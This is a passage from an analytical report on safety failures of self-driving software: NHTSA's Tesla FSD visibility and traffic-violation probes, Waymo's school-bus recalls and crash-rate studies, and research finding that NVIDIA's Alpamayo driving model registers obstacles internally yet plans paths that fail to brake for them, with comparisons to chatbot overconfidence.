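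By then the investigation had narrowed to what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, which Tesla added when it began dropping radar in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. This software is meant to recognise when the cameras are impaired, for example when a low sun washes out the image, and warn the driver early enough to take over. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, it either failed to detect common conditions that were impairing the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes of this kind. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

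So in those additional crashes, the driving software missed the vehicle ahead, and the detector also failed to warn in time that the software might be missing things.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An alert that came slightly earlier would presumably count as an effect even if the car still crashed. The update would probably not have changed the other six crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

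Tesla has also promoted a camera improvement called direct photon counting as a fix for glare. In its latest list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla whether it would have helped in each crash. NHTSA sent the letter on 2 July and set a deadline of 12 August. In its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), it extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on individual crashes and software changes.

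The investigation appears to still be open in early December 2026, as the agency has announced neither a recall nor a closure. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this stage usually takes up to 18 months, which would mean it ends by September 2027.

### Which software was driving?

The fatal crash is the easiest to match to a software version. The car almost certainly had the older planner, because the crash happened within days of the first employee tests of version 12, before any customer had the new network. The one death in this investigation is therefore evidence about a modular system with learned perception.

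The software version is not public for the other eight crashes. Carmakers have to report serious crashes that involve driver-assistance software, but *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla redacts the software version and the description of events on almost all of its reports, treating them as confidential business information. By Lambert's count, GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. The redactions were still an obstacle in November 2026, when *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on newly identified deaths. The July letter asks Tesla for the FSD version in every visibility crash, but no answer has been published.

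The incident dates give some evidence of which software was in control. The six incidents that the agency called "recent" in March 2026 almost certainly involved end-to-end software. The four crashes behind the original investigation had all happened by October 2024, when most cars still used the older software on highways, so even a car with version 12 may have been using the old planner when it crashed.

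Nine crashes would also not be enough for a before-and-after comparison without the distance each version had driven in poor visibility. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage, but only from July 2024, when customers already had version 12.

The detector is older than the end-to-end network and seems to be separate from it. In its July letter, the agency asks about two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It requests the size of each version's training set, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, and the cut-off between a degraded view and an acceptable one. These questions suggest that the detector is a trained classifier running alongside the driving software, much like the policy monitor that Pitale and colleagues placed after their planner. If so, a missed warning in a version 12 car would not show that end-to-end training was at fault.

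### How close is this to overconfidence?

The symptom is similar in that both systems carried on as if their information were good enough. DeepSeek-V3 gave dates for a birthday it had no reliable information about, and FSD kept driving on images that no longer showed the road clearly. These crashes fit Cummings's complaint that neither kind of system can judge whether its own estimate is good enough to act on.

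Nobody has published the numbers needed to check whether the detector was overconfident in the strict sense. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the confidence value at which each alert triggers, so it presumably expects the detector to produce one. If, for example, the detector puts the chance that glare has degraded the view at 60% and Tesla has set the alert to trigger at 90%, the detector may be well calibrated, and the driver gets no warning because of the threshold engineers chose. If it puts the chance at 5% while the sun is blinding the cameras, the driver again gets no warning, but the detector itself is wrong, which is much more like a chatbot's misplaced confidence.

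There is an obvious reason to set a threshold high. False alarms annoy drivers, and unnecessary braking can be dangerous, which is why Uber added its one-second pause. The agency has asked Tesla what it changed after April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless slowing in poor visibility, and what it gave up in exchange. (The agency closed its 2022 investigation of Tesla's phantom braking in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).)

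If Tesla did make the detector less sensitive to spare drivers false alarms, the cause would partly resemble the test scoring that, according to Kalai and colleagues, teaches language models to guess when unsure. A car company that hears mainly about false alarms would have a similar reason to build a car that seldom warns drivers that it can't see. This link would be more specific than shared statistics, but it would come from the developers' incentives, and a modular car could have the same problem. So far, the agency's questions only raise the possibility that Tesla made this change.

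### Missing radar, quieter alerts and inattentive drivers

The visibility crashes also have explanations unrelated to language models. Radar works in fog and sun glare, so a car with radar might have detected the vehicle ahead regardless of its planner. Newsday notes that other autonomous vehicles supplement their cameras with radar or lidar.

Tesla's engineers reportedly warned chief executive Elon Musk that cameras blinded by rain or sun could cause crashes. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) repeats that report and quotes messages in which Musk defended relying on cameras without radar. Musk conceded that adding high-resolution radar would be better than using cameras alone, but wrote that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar made the combined signal noisier. His argument has some merit, since stray radar echoes can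 make a car brake unnecessarily. Electrek's reporter replied that suitable radars already existed.

The document in Electrek's title is "Radar Saves Us", an internal paper that Tesla gave to investigators. NHTSA wrote that it appeared particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limitations of a camera-only system. Electrek expects it to show that Tesla knew radar would detect things that cameras miss. This may be right, but the paper's contents are not public, and the title alone is weak evidence.

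The lack of radar is a good explanation for missing a vehicle, but not for failing to give a warning. Software can recognise a washed-out image without radar, because it looks different from a clear one. The detector existed because Tesla had removed radar.

The alert's design may have mattered too. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked for the reasons and any safety studies. A less noticeable alert could explain why some drivers reacted late, but not the fatal crash, which happened before 2024, or any crash in which the detector never triggered an alert.

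Drivers were supposed to be watching, but the agency suggests in its letter that they may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The agency asks Tesla to account for 15 public statements, including the company's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed these claims would have had less reason to take over in fog. But inattention only explains why nobody corrected the software's mistake, not why the software made it.

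Some crashes, though, may not involve a software mistake. In June 2026, a Tesla in Texas ran into a house and killed a woman inside. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

### Red lights and wrong lanes

The second investigation, PE25012, opened on 7 October 2025 and covers about 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The document breaks most of them down by type:

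| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light, not stopping fully, or misreading the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some reports allege more than one of these, so adding up the rows would count those reports more than once. By 3 December 2025, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. The complaints are drivers' own accounts, and the totals don't show how often FSD handles red lights correctly.

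These cases are probably better evidence about end-to-end driving than the visibility crashes. All 14 crash reports have higher numbers than the four that prompted the original visibility investigation, one of which covers the fatal crash that Tesla reported in June 2024. If the agency numbers reports in order, Tesla filed all 14 after that one, when version 12 was already driving customers' cars on city streets. But Tesla took seven months to report the fatal crash, so a few of the 14 could also have been reported late and involve older software.

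The lack of radar is also a much weaker explanation for the red-light crashes, because radar can't tell a red light from a green one. Glare could still hide a signal from the cameras, but at least some of the cars appear to have stopped completely before entering the junction, so the software was evidently responding to something.

There are several plausible reasons why it then moved off. The network may have mistaken the next lane's green light for its own, which is one of the errors that Hawke and colleagues warned would be hard to diagnose from outside. It may have followed the cars beside it, the shortcut that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua described. It may also have overgeneralized from human drivers, who in most of the United States may turn right after stopping at a red light. In that case it would have learned the sequence of stopping and then going, but not that the sequence is legal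 only when turning right. This last error would be the closest to a language model's tendency to continue a passage in the usual way, but nobody has published an experiment that distinguishes between the three explanations.

NHTSA has asked for records that could help distinguish a car that mistook a red light for green from one that correctly registered the red light and planned to go anyway. For each crash, it wants a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing what FSD perceived about the signals and lane markings, whether this was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. The NTSB published a similar second-by-second record for the Uber crash. Some complaints allege that the screen showed the wrong signal, which suggests a perception error if the screen and the planner use the same information.

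Several of the incidents took place at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and the agency concluded that the problem might be repeatable. Errors that recur in one place are unlikely to be random, so something about the intersection, such as the position of its traffic lights or an entry in the map, may have caused them.

If the important difference was one that should not matter to a driver, the failure resembles the brittleness of a chatbot that fails on one wording of a question. If the difference was a wrong map entry, the failure is more like that of the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian because of a map error. Tesla has since acted to address the problem at Joppa, but the public documents don't show whether it corrected a map, retrained the network or did something else.

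Driver inattention may also matter less here, because a car that waits at a red light and then suddenly sets off gives even an attentive driver little time to brake. Many drivers told regulators that their cars gave no warning, according to PBS's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes*. The investigation focuses on whether such manoeuvres happen too unexpectedly for a driver to supervise.

The investigation has moved slowly. Reuters' *Tesla gets 5-week extension in US probe of Full Self-Driving traffic violations* (2026) reported that Tesla asked for more time in January 2026 because it had to review thousands of records by hand. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) later moved the final deadline for the crash timelines to 17 April. The agency has not announced an upgrade or a closure since then, so the case appears to remain a preliminary evaluation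 as of early December 2026.

A newer complaint concerns cars meant to operate without a supervising driver. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, DP26010, about Tesla's robotaxis, which the agency estimates number 1,000. The file lists four incidents, none of them a crash, and the petitioner's evidence is three videos. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*), and only a grant would open a formal defect investigation.

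If the petition is right, an inattentive driver can't be part of the explanation. The cars may have missed the signs or failed to determine that the lower limit applied at that hour. They may also have learned to speed from human drivers. A network that imitates people can pick up their bad habits, just as a language model can repeat a falsehood common in its training text. A network can do either without being poor at its task or overconfident about what it has learned.

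## Waymo's mixed system, school buses and crash rates

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had about 3,900 robotaxis in mid-2026, while NHTSA estimated that Tesla had 1,000. Waymo uses a mixed system and has published far more than Tesla about how its software works. It has also published enough mileage data for researchers to calculate crash rates. Its best-documented failure is driving past stopped school buses, which continued after Waymo changed its software to fix the problem.

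### Joint training with a separate check

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large "foundation model" with three parts. An encoder turns camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and their attributes, along with embeddings, which are numbers that can capture details the list leaves out. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead, and the model can prompt the car to turn around even though the lanes may be clear. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's own path.

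During training, corrections pass through the whole model, as they do in an end-to-end policy. The embeddings also ease the problem Hawke and colleagues described, because they can give the planner more information about a woman wheeling a bicycle than the label "pedestrian" or "cyclist" would. Engineers and other programs can still read the list of objects. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate it.

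Each path then goes to a validation layer, a separate program that can reject it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws, and Waymo considers it essential because nobody can easily tell how a pure end-to-end system decides what to do. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, supports the same argument by pointing to chatbots. He says that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", and that a car has no refresh button. Like the other executives who argue from chatbots, he was promoting his own company's design.

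Waymo calls the layer independent, but it is unclear how independent it is. The layer is partly learned, and the decoder that generates the paths also generates signals for checking them. If the layer relies on those signals to tell whether a bus's red lights are flashing, one mistake could cause both the planner and the layer to fail.

Some of Waymo's research is also very close to language modelling. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke presented MotionLM, a 2023 Waymo model that forecasts traffic as if it were a conversation, treating each road user's path as a sentence and small movements as the words. Its architecture resembles that of a large language model. Cummings's comparison between guessing the next word and guessing the next movement applies almost literally to MotionLM, though it is not clear how much of the model runs in Waymo's cars.

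### Cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on

American drivers generally have to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side.

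*Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reported that the Atlanta station WXIA-TV broadcast a video that month of a Waymo passing a school bus. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought there had very likely been other incidents.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to keep cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the way. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company corrected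 the software in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

The Austin school district did not think this was enough. According to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, the district wrote to Waymo on 20 November that five violations had occurred since the company's letter of 5 November, which said the updates were in place. The five violations are weaker evidence against the correction than they appear, because the rollout only began on 5 November and some of those cars may still have had the old software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service at school times. Waymo filed the recall five days later. The filing covered 3,067 vehicles and listed 12 citations and no collisions.

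Violations continued in January 2026, when every car should have had the correction. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the Austin district had counted 24 by mid-month.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March", in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). A recall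 query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the correction failed.

"Most" also needs a time scale. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the query opened almost a year later. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 35 school weeks. Most would have come after the correction, even though the weekly rate had fallen by about 60%. Waymo's fleet was also driving more, and schools had begun looking for violations. But Waymo presented the correction as a remedy, which should reduce incidents by more than 60%. A lack of citations doesn't prove a lack of violations, particularly over months that include the summer holidays.

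### Did the same error come back?

Waymo fixed how its cars behaved around school buses, but the same behaviour appeared again in other encounters. From outside, this looks like what sometimes happens with chatbots, when developers correct a wrong answer to one question and the same mistake returns when a user rewords it. But the best-documented later Waymo incident had an at least partly different cause.

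NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. While it waited, three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a Waymo remote assistant in Michigan, who wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

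This is close to the opposite of overconfidence. The car stopped and asked for help, which is roughly what Kalai and colleagues want language models to do when they are unsure. It also stayed where it was while three other vehicles went by, so it was not simply copying the traffic. The human assistant gave the false answer. The software contributed to the failure by accepting it, though it is not clear whether the car's cameras gave it good reason to reject the answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

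The original fault seems to have been a conflict between two aims, staying stopped for a school bus and keeping out of a bus's way. Waymo changed the software so that the second no longer outweighed the first. It's unclear from the recall report whether engineers had written that priority by hand or a network had learned it. Either way, the trouble began when a new prediction method supplied the wrong input to an existing feature, so the fault lay in how one part of the system passed information to another, as in the Uber car. It is more like a chatbot following the less important of two conflicting instructions than one inventing a birthday.

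Another Waymo recall involved a similar conflict. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo described seven cars that drove between cones into closed motorway lanes near San Francisco on 18 May 2026. Waymo blamed software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. This explanation leaves open whether perception failed, because the cars may have recognised the construction zone and entered it anyway.

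Rarity in the training data is a less convincing explanation for the original school-bus fault. Waymo says the behaviour first appeared with the August release, and the company presumably still had its earlier recordings of school buses. Rarity could still explain some later incidents, for instance if a bus stood at an unusual angle or its stop arm was partly hidden.

The episode fits less well with the argument that separate components make software easier to correct. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warned that engineers could not fix one mistake in an end-to-end system without risking others. But a change to prediction disrupted how Waymo's cars behaved around buses, even though the system has explicit outputs, and Cruise had also traced its bus crash to a software release. Waymo's engineers did find a specific cause within about a month, and explicit outputs should make such causes easier to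 find.

It is also puzzling that the validation layer didn't stop the cars. Driving past an extended stop arm breaks a traffic law, and Waymo describes the layer as checking every path against traffic laws. The layer may not have covered this law, may have received the same wrong information as the planner, or may have treated a remote assistant's answer as permission.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA requested records that could settle most of this: synchronised video of each incident with the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, the role of remote assistants, and an explanation of the software's decisions. It also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. The answers are not public, and Bot Mutiny, which read the query's opening document, reports that NHTSA keeps even the total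 number of incidents confidential. The public documents establish that the behaviour continued and give a fairly specific cause for the first wave of incidents. They describe only one of the later incidents in detail, and nobody outside the investigations can tell whether it was typical.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers takes mileage as well as incidents, and Waymo is one of the few operators that publish it.

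The most recent independent comparison is by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. They found that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). An earlier peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

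Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. In September 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than its human benchmark over 270 million miles. The counts on Waymo's safety page imply about seven such crashes, compared with about 94 expected from the benchmark. Quartz (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over the 220 million miles to March.

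The 68% reduction is smaller than these others partly because the institute included minor crashes, whereas the larger reductions are for crashes that injure people, and a robotaxi often has nobody in it to injure. Jang found that the driverless cars had no passengers in 52% of their crashes. In a sample of crashes that Jang judged comparable, 28% of the driverless ones caused an injury, against 66% of those with human drivers. When Jang left out the empty cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty seats accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty seats can't explain the fall in pedestrian injuries, since a car hurts a pedestrian just as much when it has no passengers.

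Human-driven cars are also older on average, and newer ones have better safety equipment. To account for this, insurance researchers also compared Waymo with recent-model human-driven cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those newer cars, almost as large a difference as for all cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Car age therefore explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

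Jang's data also bear on phantom braking. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as another vehicle hit them. Human drivers, by definition, are on each side of these crashes about equally often. Good driving may explain part of the difference, since a car that keeps its distance seldom runs into anyone, but phantom braking could contribute too. Jang saw no sign of phantom braking, because the driverless cars in rear-end crashes were not unusually likely to be stationary at impact (52%, against 65% for human-driven cars). That check seems weak, since a car that brakes suddenly in moving traffic may well still be moving when the car behind hits it.

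Deaths are too rare to compare with any confidence. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause only three or four deaths over Waymo's 270 million miles. None of these figures include the school-bus violations, because no collision occurred. The violations are therefore as easy to miss in an average as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's fallen motorcyclist.

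Still, Waymo's cars don't crash more often than human drivers, which is evidence against simply predicting AI-driven cars' crash rates from chatbots' mistakes, though Waymo would credit its sensors and separate checks, which chatbots don't have.

### No clean comparison with Tesla

There appears to be no comparable crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis. Counts of crash reports can't replace one. Tesla's large share of driver-assistance reports, for example, probably reflects the size of its fleet more than its risk per mile. Jang's method doesn't require mileage, because it compares the kinds of crashes rather than their frequency. But it can't cover Tesla's robotaxis yet, because the national data on human crashes that Jang used end in 2024 and Tesla's service started in June 2025.

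Even with a crash rate for each company, we could not attribute the difference to Waymo using a mixed system and Tesla an end-to-end policy. Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, which Tesla's lack, and drive on roads Waymo has mapped in detail. Waymo also improves its record, regardless of software, by withdrawing from some roads when problems arise, as it did from motorways after the construction-zone incidents.

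A crash rate measures the software and its human helpers together, and human supervision also differs between Tesla and Waymo. Many Teslas running Full Self-Driving have a driver who can prevent a crash, while Waymo's cars can request advice from a remote assistant. Cummings argued in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that truly self-driving cars don't exist, because people supervise all of them remotely. Her example was a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic while they waited for their remote operators.

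Crash counts also depend on reporting rules. NHTSA makes operators report far more minor crashes than drivers would report to the police, and companies fill in the forms differently. Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, but Cruise entered a remote operator. When Jang selected only the crashes marked "None", 455 of the 456 were Waymo's. Towing is a misleading measure of severity, because operators tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, however light the damage. The files contain 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did, even though the automated car was usually standing still when it was hit.

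Comparing Waymo's own software versions might be a better test of architecture. The company says it began with many specialised modules and has since merged them into fewer, larger models. Crash rates for each version, on the same roads and with the same sensors, would come much closer to isolating the effect of the design, but Waymo's headline figures combine all versions.

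## A driving model that detects an obstacle and does not brake

When a Tesla or a Waymo drives where it shouldn't, outsiders usually can't tell whether the software missed something or detected it and drove on anyway. If a model's weights are public, researchers can test which one happened. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests Alpamayo-1.5, a driving VLA from NVIDIA, and concludes that it often plans to drive into obstacles that its internal representation clearly records. Marco Pavone, one of the paper's four authors, directs autonomous-vehicle research at NVIDIA, so the criticism comes partly from inside the company.

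### How Alpamayo produces a path

Alpamayo-1.5 has two main parts. A vision-language model with 8.2 billion parameters takes in images, text and the car's ego history, and writes a reasoning trace. The action expert, a smaller network with 2.3 billion parameters, then generates the car's path. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the images come from four cameras and span 0.4 seconds. The ego history contains 16 positions recorded ten times a second, which is about 1.5 seconds of motion. The generated path covers the next 6.4 seconds.

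The action expert uses flow matching, which starts from random values for acceleration and curvature and adjusts them in small steps until they describe a plausible path. At each step it uses the vision-language model's internal state, which contains information from the images, the ego history and the trace. A different random start gives a different path, so Cercola and colleagues usually generated six paths for each scene.

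*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first version, describes three stages of training. The model first learned to imitate recorded human driving, then to write explanations for the driver's actions. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded good explanations and paths that matched them, and penalised collisions, jerky movement and departures from the human driver's path. NVIDIA reported that this stage improved the agreement between explanations and paths by 37%. The company had therefore already tried to prevent the mismatch that Cercola and colleagues later found.

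### Three reasons a model might not brake

Cercola and colleagues separate three possible causes of a path that runs through an obstacle. The obstacle may be missing from the model's internal representation. The action expert may be unable to produce a suitable braking path, even when the model has the information. Or the model may represent the obstacle and be able to brake, but the obstacle has too little influence on the path. They call this last case a "perception–action binding gap". The cause matters because a better camera would not help a model that already represents the obstacle.

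To measure influence, they change the obstacle and hold everything else fixed. If e is the ego history, the influence of the obstacle is

Δ(e) = D(q(with obstacle, e), q(without obstacle, e))

where q is the distribution of paths that the model generates and D measures how far apart two distributions are. In practice they use simpler quantities, mainly how far forward the path goes and whether the car's outline would overlap the obstacle's at any point. They call an overlap a footprint intrusion.

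The main experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator. The researchers built pairs of scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. In 144 obstacle scenes at six sites, 58.1% of the planned paths entered the obstacle's footprint. At six other sites, with different layouts and scenery, 65.0% did.

Some of these intrusions were unavoidable. The distances appear to run from the driving car's rear axle to the centre of the obstacle, so a stopped car "8 metres" ahead is only about two metres from the driving car's front bumper. When the researchers later supplied the obstacle's exact position and forced the model to respond to it, 14.5% of paths at the first six sites still intruded, all of them in the 8-metre scenes. Better braking could therefore have lowered the intrusion rate by about 44 percentage points.

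To test whether the model had missed the obstacles, the researchers trained a simple classifier on its internal visual representation to tell scenes with an obstacle from scenes without one. The classifier achieved an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.998, which means it would score a randomly chosen scene with an obstacle above a randomly chosen scene without one 99.8% of the time. Yet every scene with an obstacle at 8 to 12 metres produced intrusions. Most of the paths at 8 metres did brake almost to a stop, but too late.

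The classifier shows that the model's representation contains at least the information that something was in the way, so a lack of that information cannot explain why the model did not brake. It does not show that the model uses the information.

Testing a single plan can also mislead, because a car replans many times a second and might correct itself as it gets closer. The researchers therefore ran closed-loop tests in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, which reconstructs real drives. They put a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 scenes. The car had a frontal collision in about one in four runs of the unedited scenes and about four in five runs with the added vehicle. It could have stopped for that vehicle by braking at no more than 1.4 m/s², whereas hard braking on a dry road reaches about 8 m/s². The collision rate in the unedited scenes suggests that these simulations are difficult for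 the model anyway, so neither rate describes how often it would crash on real roads.

Because an inserted vehicle may look unnatural, a stricter test used a car already in the recording and stopped it at a place it had really occupied. In 24 scenes, Alpamayo could avoid the stopped car only by braking. It slowed by about 2 m/s compared with matching runs in which the other car kept moving, but it still touched the stopped car in 13 of the 24 scenes. It never touched the other car in the matching runs. With so few scenes, the true contact rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters, but even a third is far too high to justify such gentle braking.

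### The path follows the car's own speed

How far the car plans to travel seems to depend much more on the ego history than on what the cameras show. Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time on 120 ordinary clips. Removing the ego history shifted the path along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. The ratio was about twelve in another 120 clips that NVIDIA had flagged as unusual, with roadworks or crowds of pedestrians. The cameras had much more influence on steering.

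This comparison is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because a car's position in six seconds depends mostly on its current speed, and any planner would go badly wrong without that information. The researchers also examined 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead, and found that the planned distance had a correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and 0.009 with the distance to the object. But most of those objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, which a good driver would pass. The matched scenes and the closed-loop runs are better evidence that the model responds too weakly to obstacles.

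The reasoning trace had even less influence than the cameras, since swapping traces between clips moved the path least of all. In another CARLA test, the researchers rotated a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of facing along it. The share of traces with an instruction to stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

Two things could explain part of this large mismatch without any fault in the model. If most planned paths at this range already had the car braking almost to a stop, they could not get much shorter. Also, a car is longer than it is wide, so turning it sideways moves its nearest edge more than a metre further away. A careful driver could then go slightly further, and the planned distance did increase. Cercola and colleagues treat the test only as supporting evidence, because turning the vehicle changed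 the images as well as the trace.

In *ReactBench-AD*, a separate group (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) found much the same failure with different methods. They inserted pedestrians and cars into real camera images, directly on the route the recorded car went on to drive. When they inserted a pedestrian, Alpamayo-1.5's traces usually mentioned the pedestrian and the need to slow or stop, but most of its paths did not slow the car enough. Its best result was for a standing pedestrian whom the car would reach in two seconds, and even then 62% of the paths were unsafe.

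The results for stationary cars complicate the diagnosis. In its traces, Alpamayo-1.5 described the inserted car as stationary in only 33% of cases, and more often recommended keeping a distance from it, as if it were moving traffic. The AUC of 0.998 shows that the model represents the presence of an obstacle, but a driver also needs to know whether a car ahead is moving, and the model may not represent that nearly as well. Some of the contacts with stopped cars may therefore be perception failures. The pedestrian results fit the binding gap better, because the traces identified both the danger and the right response.

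### Why ordinary tests miss the failure

On the 273 real scenes, only 2.5% of Alpamayo's paths entered an object's footprint. Anyone who ran just this test would think the model handled stationary objects well. (The figure itself needs some caution. Cercola and colleagues also report that all six paths intruded in 21.5% of real scenes, which can't be true of the same scenes and inputs, and they don't explain the difference.)

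The low rate is possible because human drivers brake early, so recordings contain very few moments when a car is still approaching a stationary obstacle at speed. The researchers found only a handful in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. In most other recordings of a hazard, the driver has already begun to slow, so a model can match the recording by continuing the slowdown in the ego history, regardless of what the cameras show. To expose the failure, testers have to add or remove the hazard while keeping the car's motion the same, which they can't do with a recording alone.

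A driving model can score better on standard tests while reacting less well to obstacles. Theodoridis and colleagues tested ReCogDrive, another driving VLA, after each of its three training stages. Its score on a standard driving benchmark rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8. They also inserted a stationary car and measured how much the share of safe paths increased when the model had the car in view. That increase fell from 10.4 percentage points to 4.9 and then 3.3. The first drop may be partly due to a change in the component that generates the path, but the second can't be.

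NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 is newer and larger than Alpamayo-1.5 and scores slightly higher in the company's closed-loop test, at 1.50 against 1.37 (NVIDIA, 2026). But when Theodoridis and colleagues put a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, the share of safe paths rose by only 16 percentage points for Alpamayo 2, compared with 36 for Alpamayo-1.5. Alpamayo 2 braked less, although both models recognised the pedestrian about equally often.

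### Policies that copy the past

Researchers in imitation learning described a closely related failure long before driving models wrote reasoning traces. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so it learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions very well, but on the road it fails to brake for pedestrians, because the light comes on only after braking has started. The other network's images don't show the light, so it has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrians themselves.

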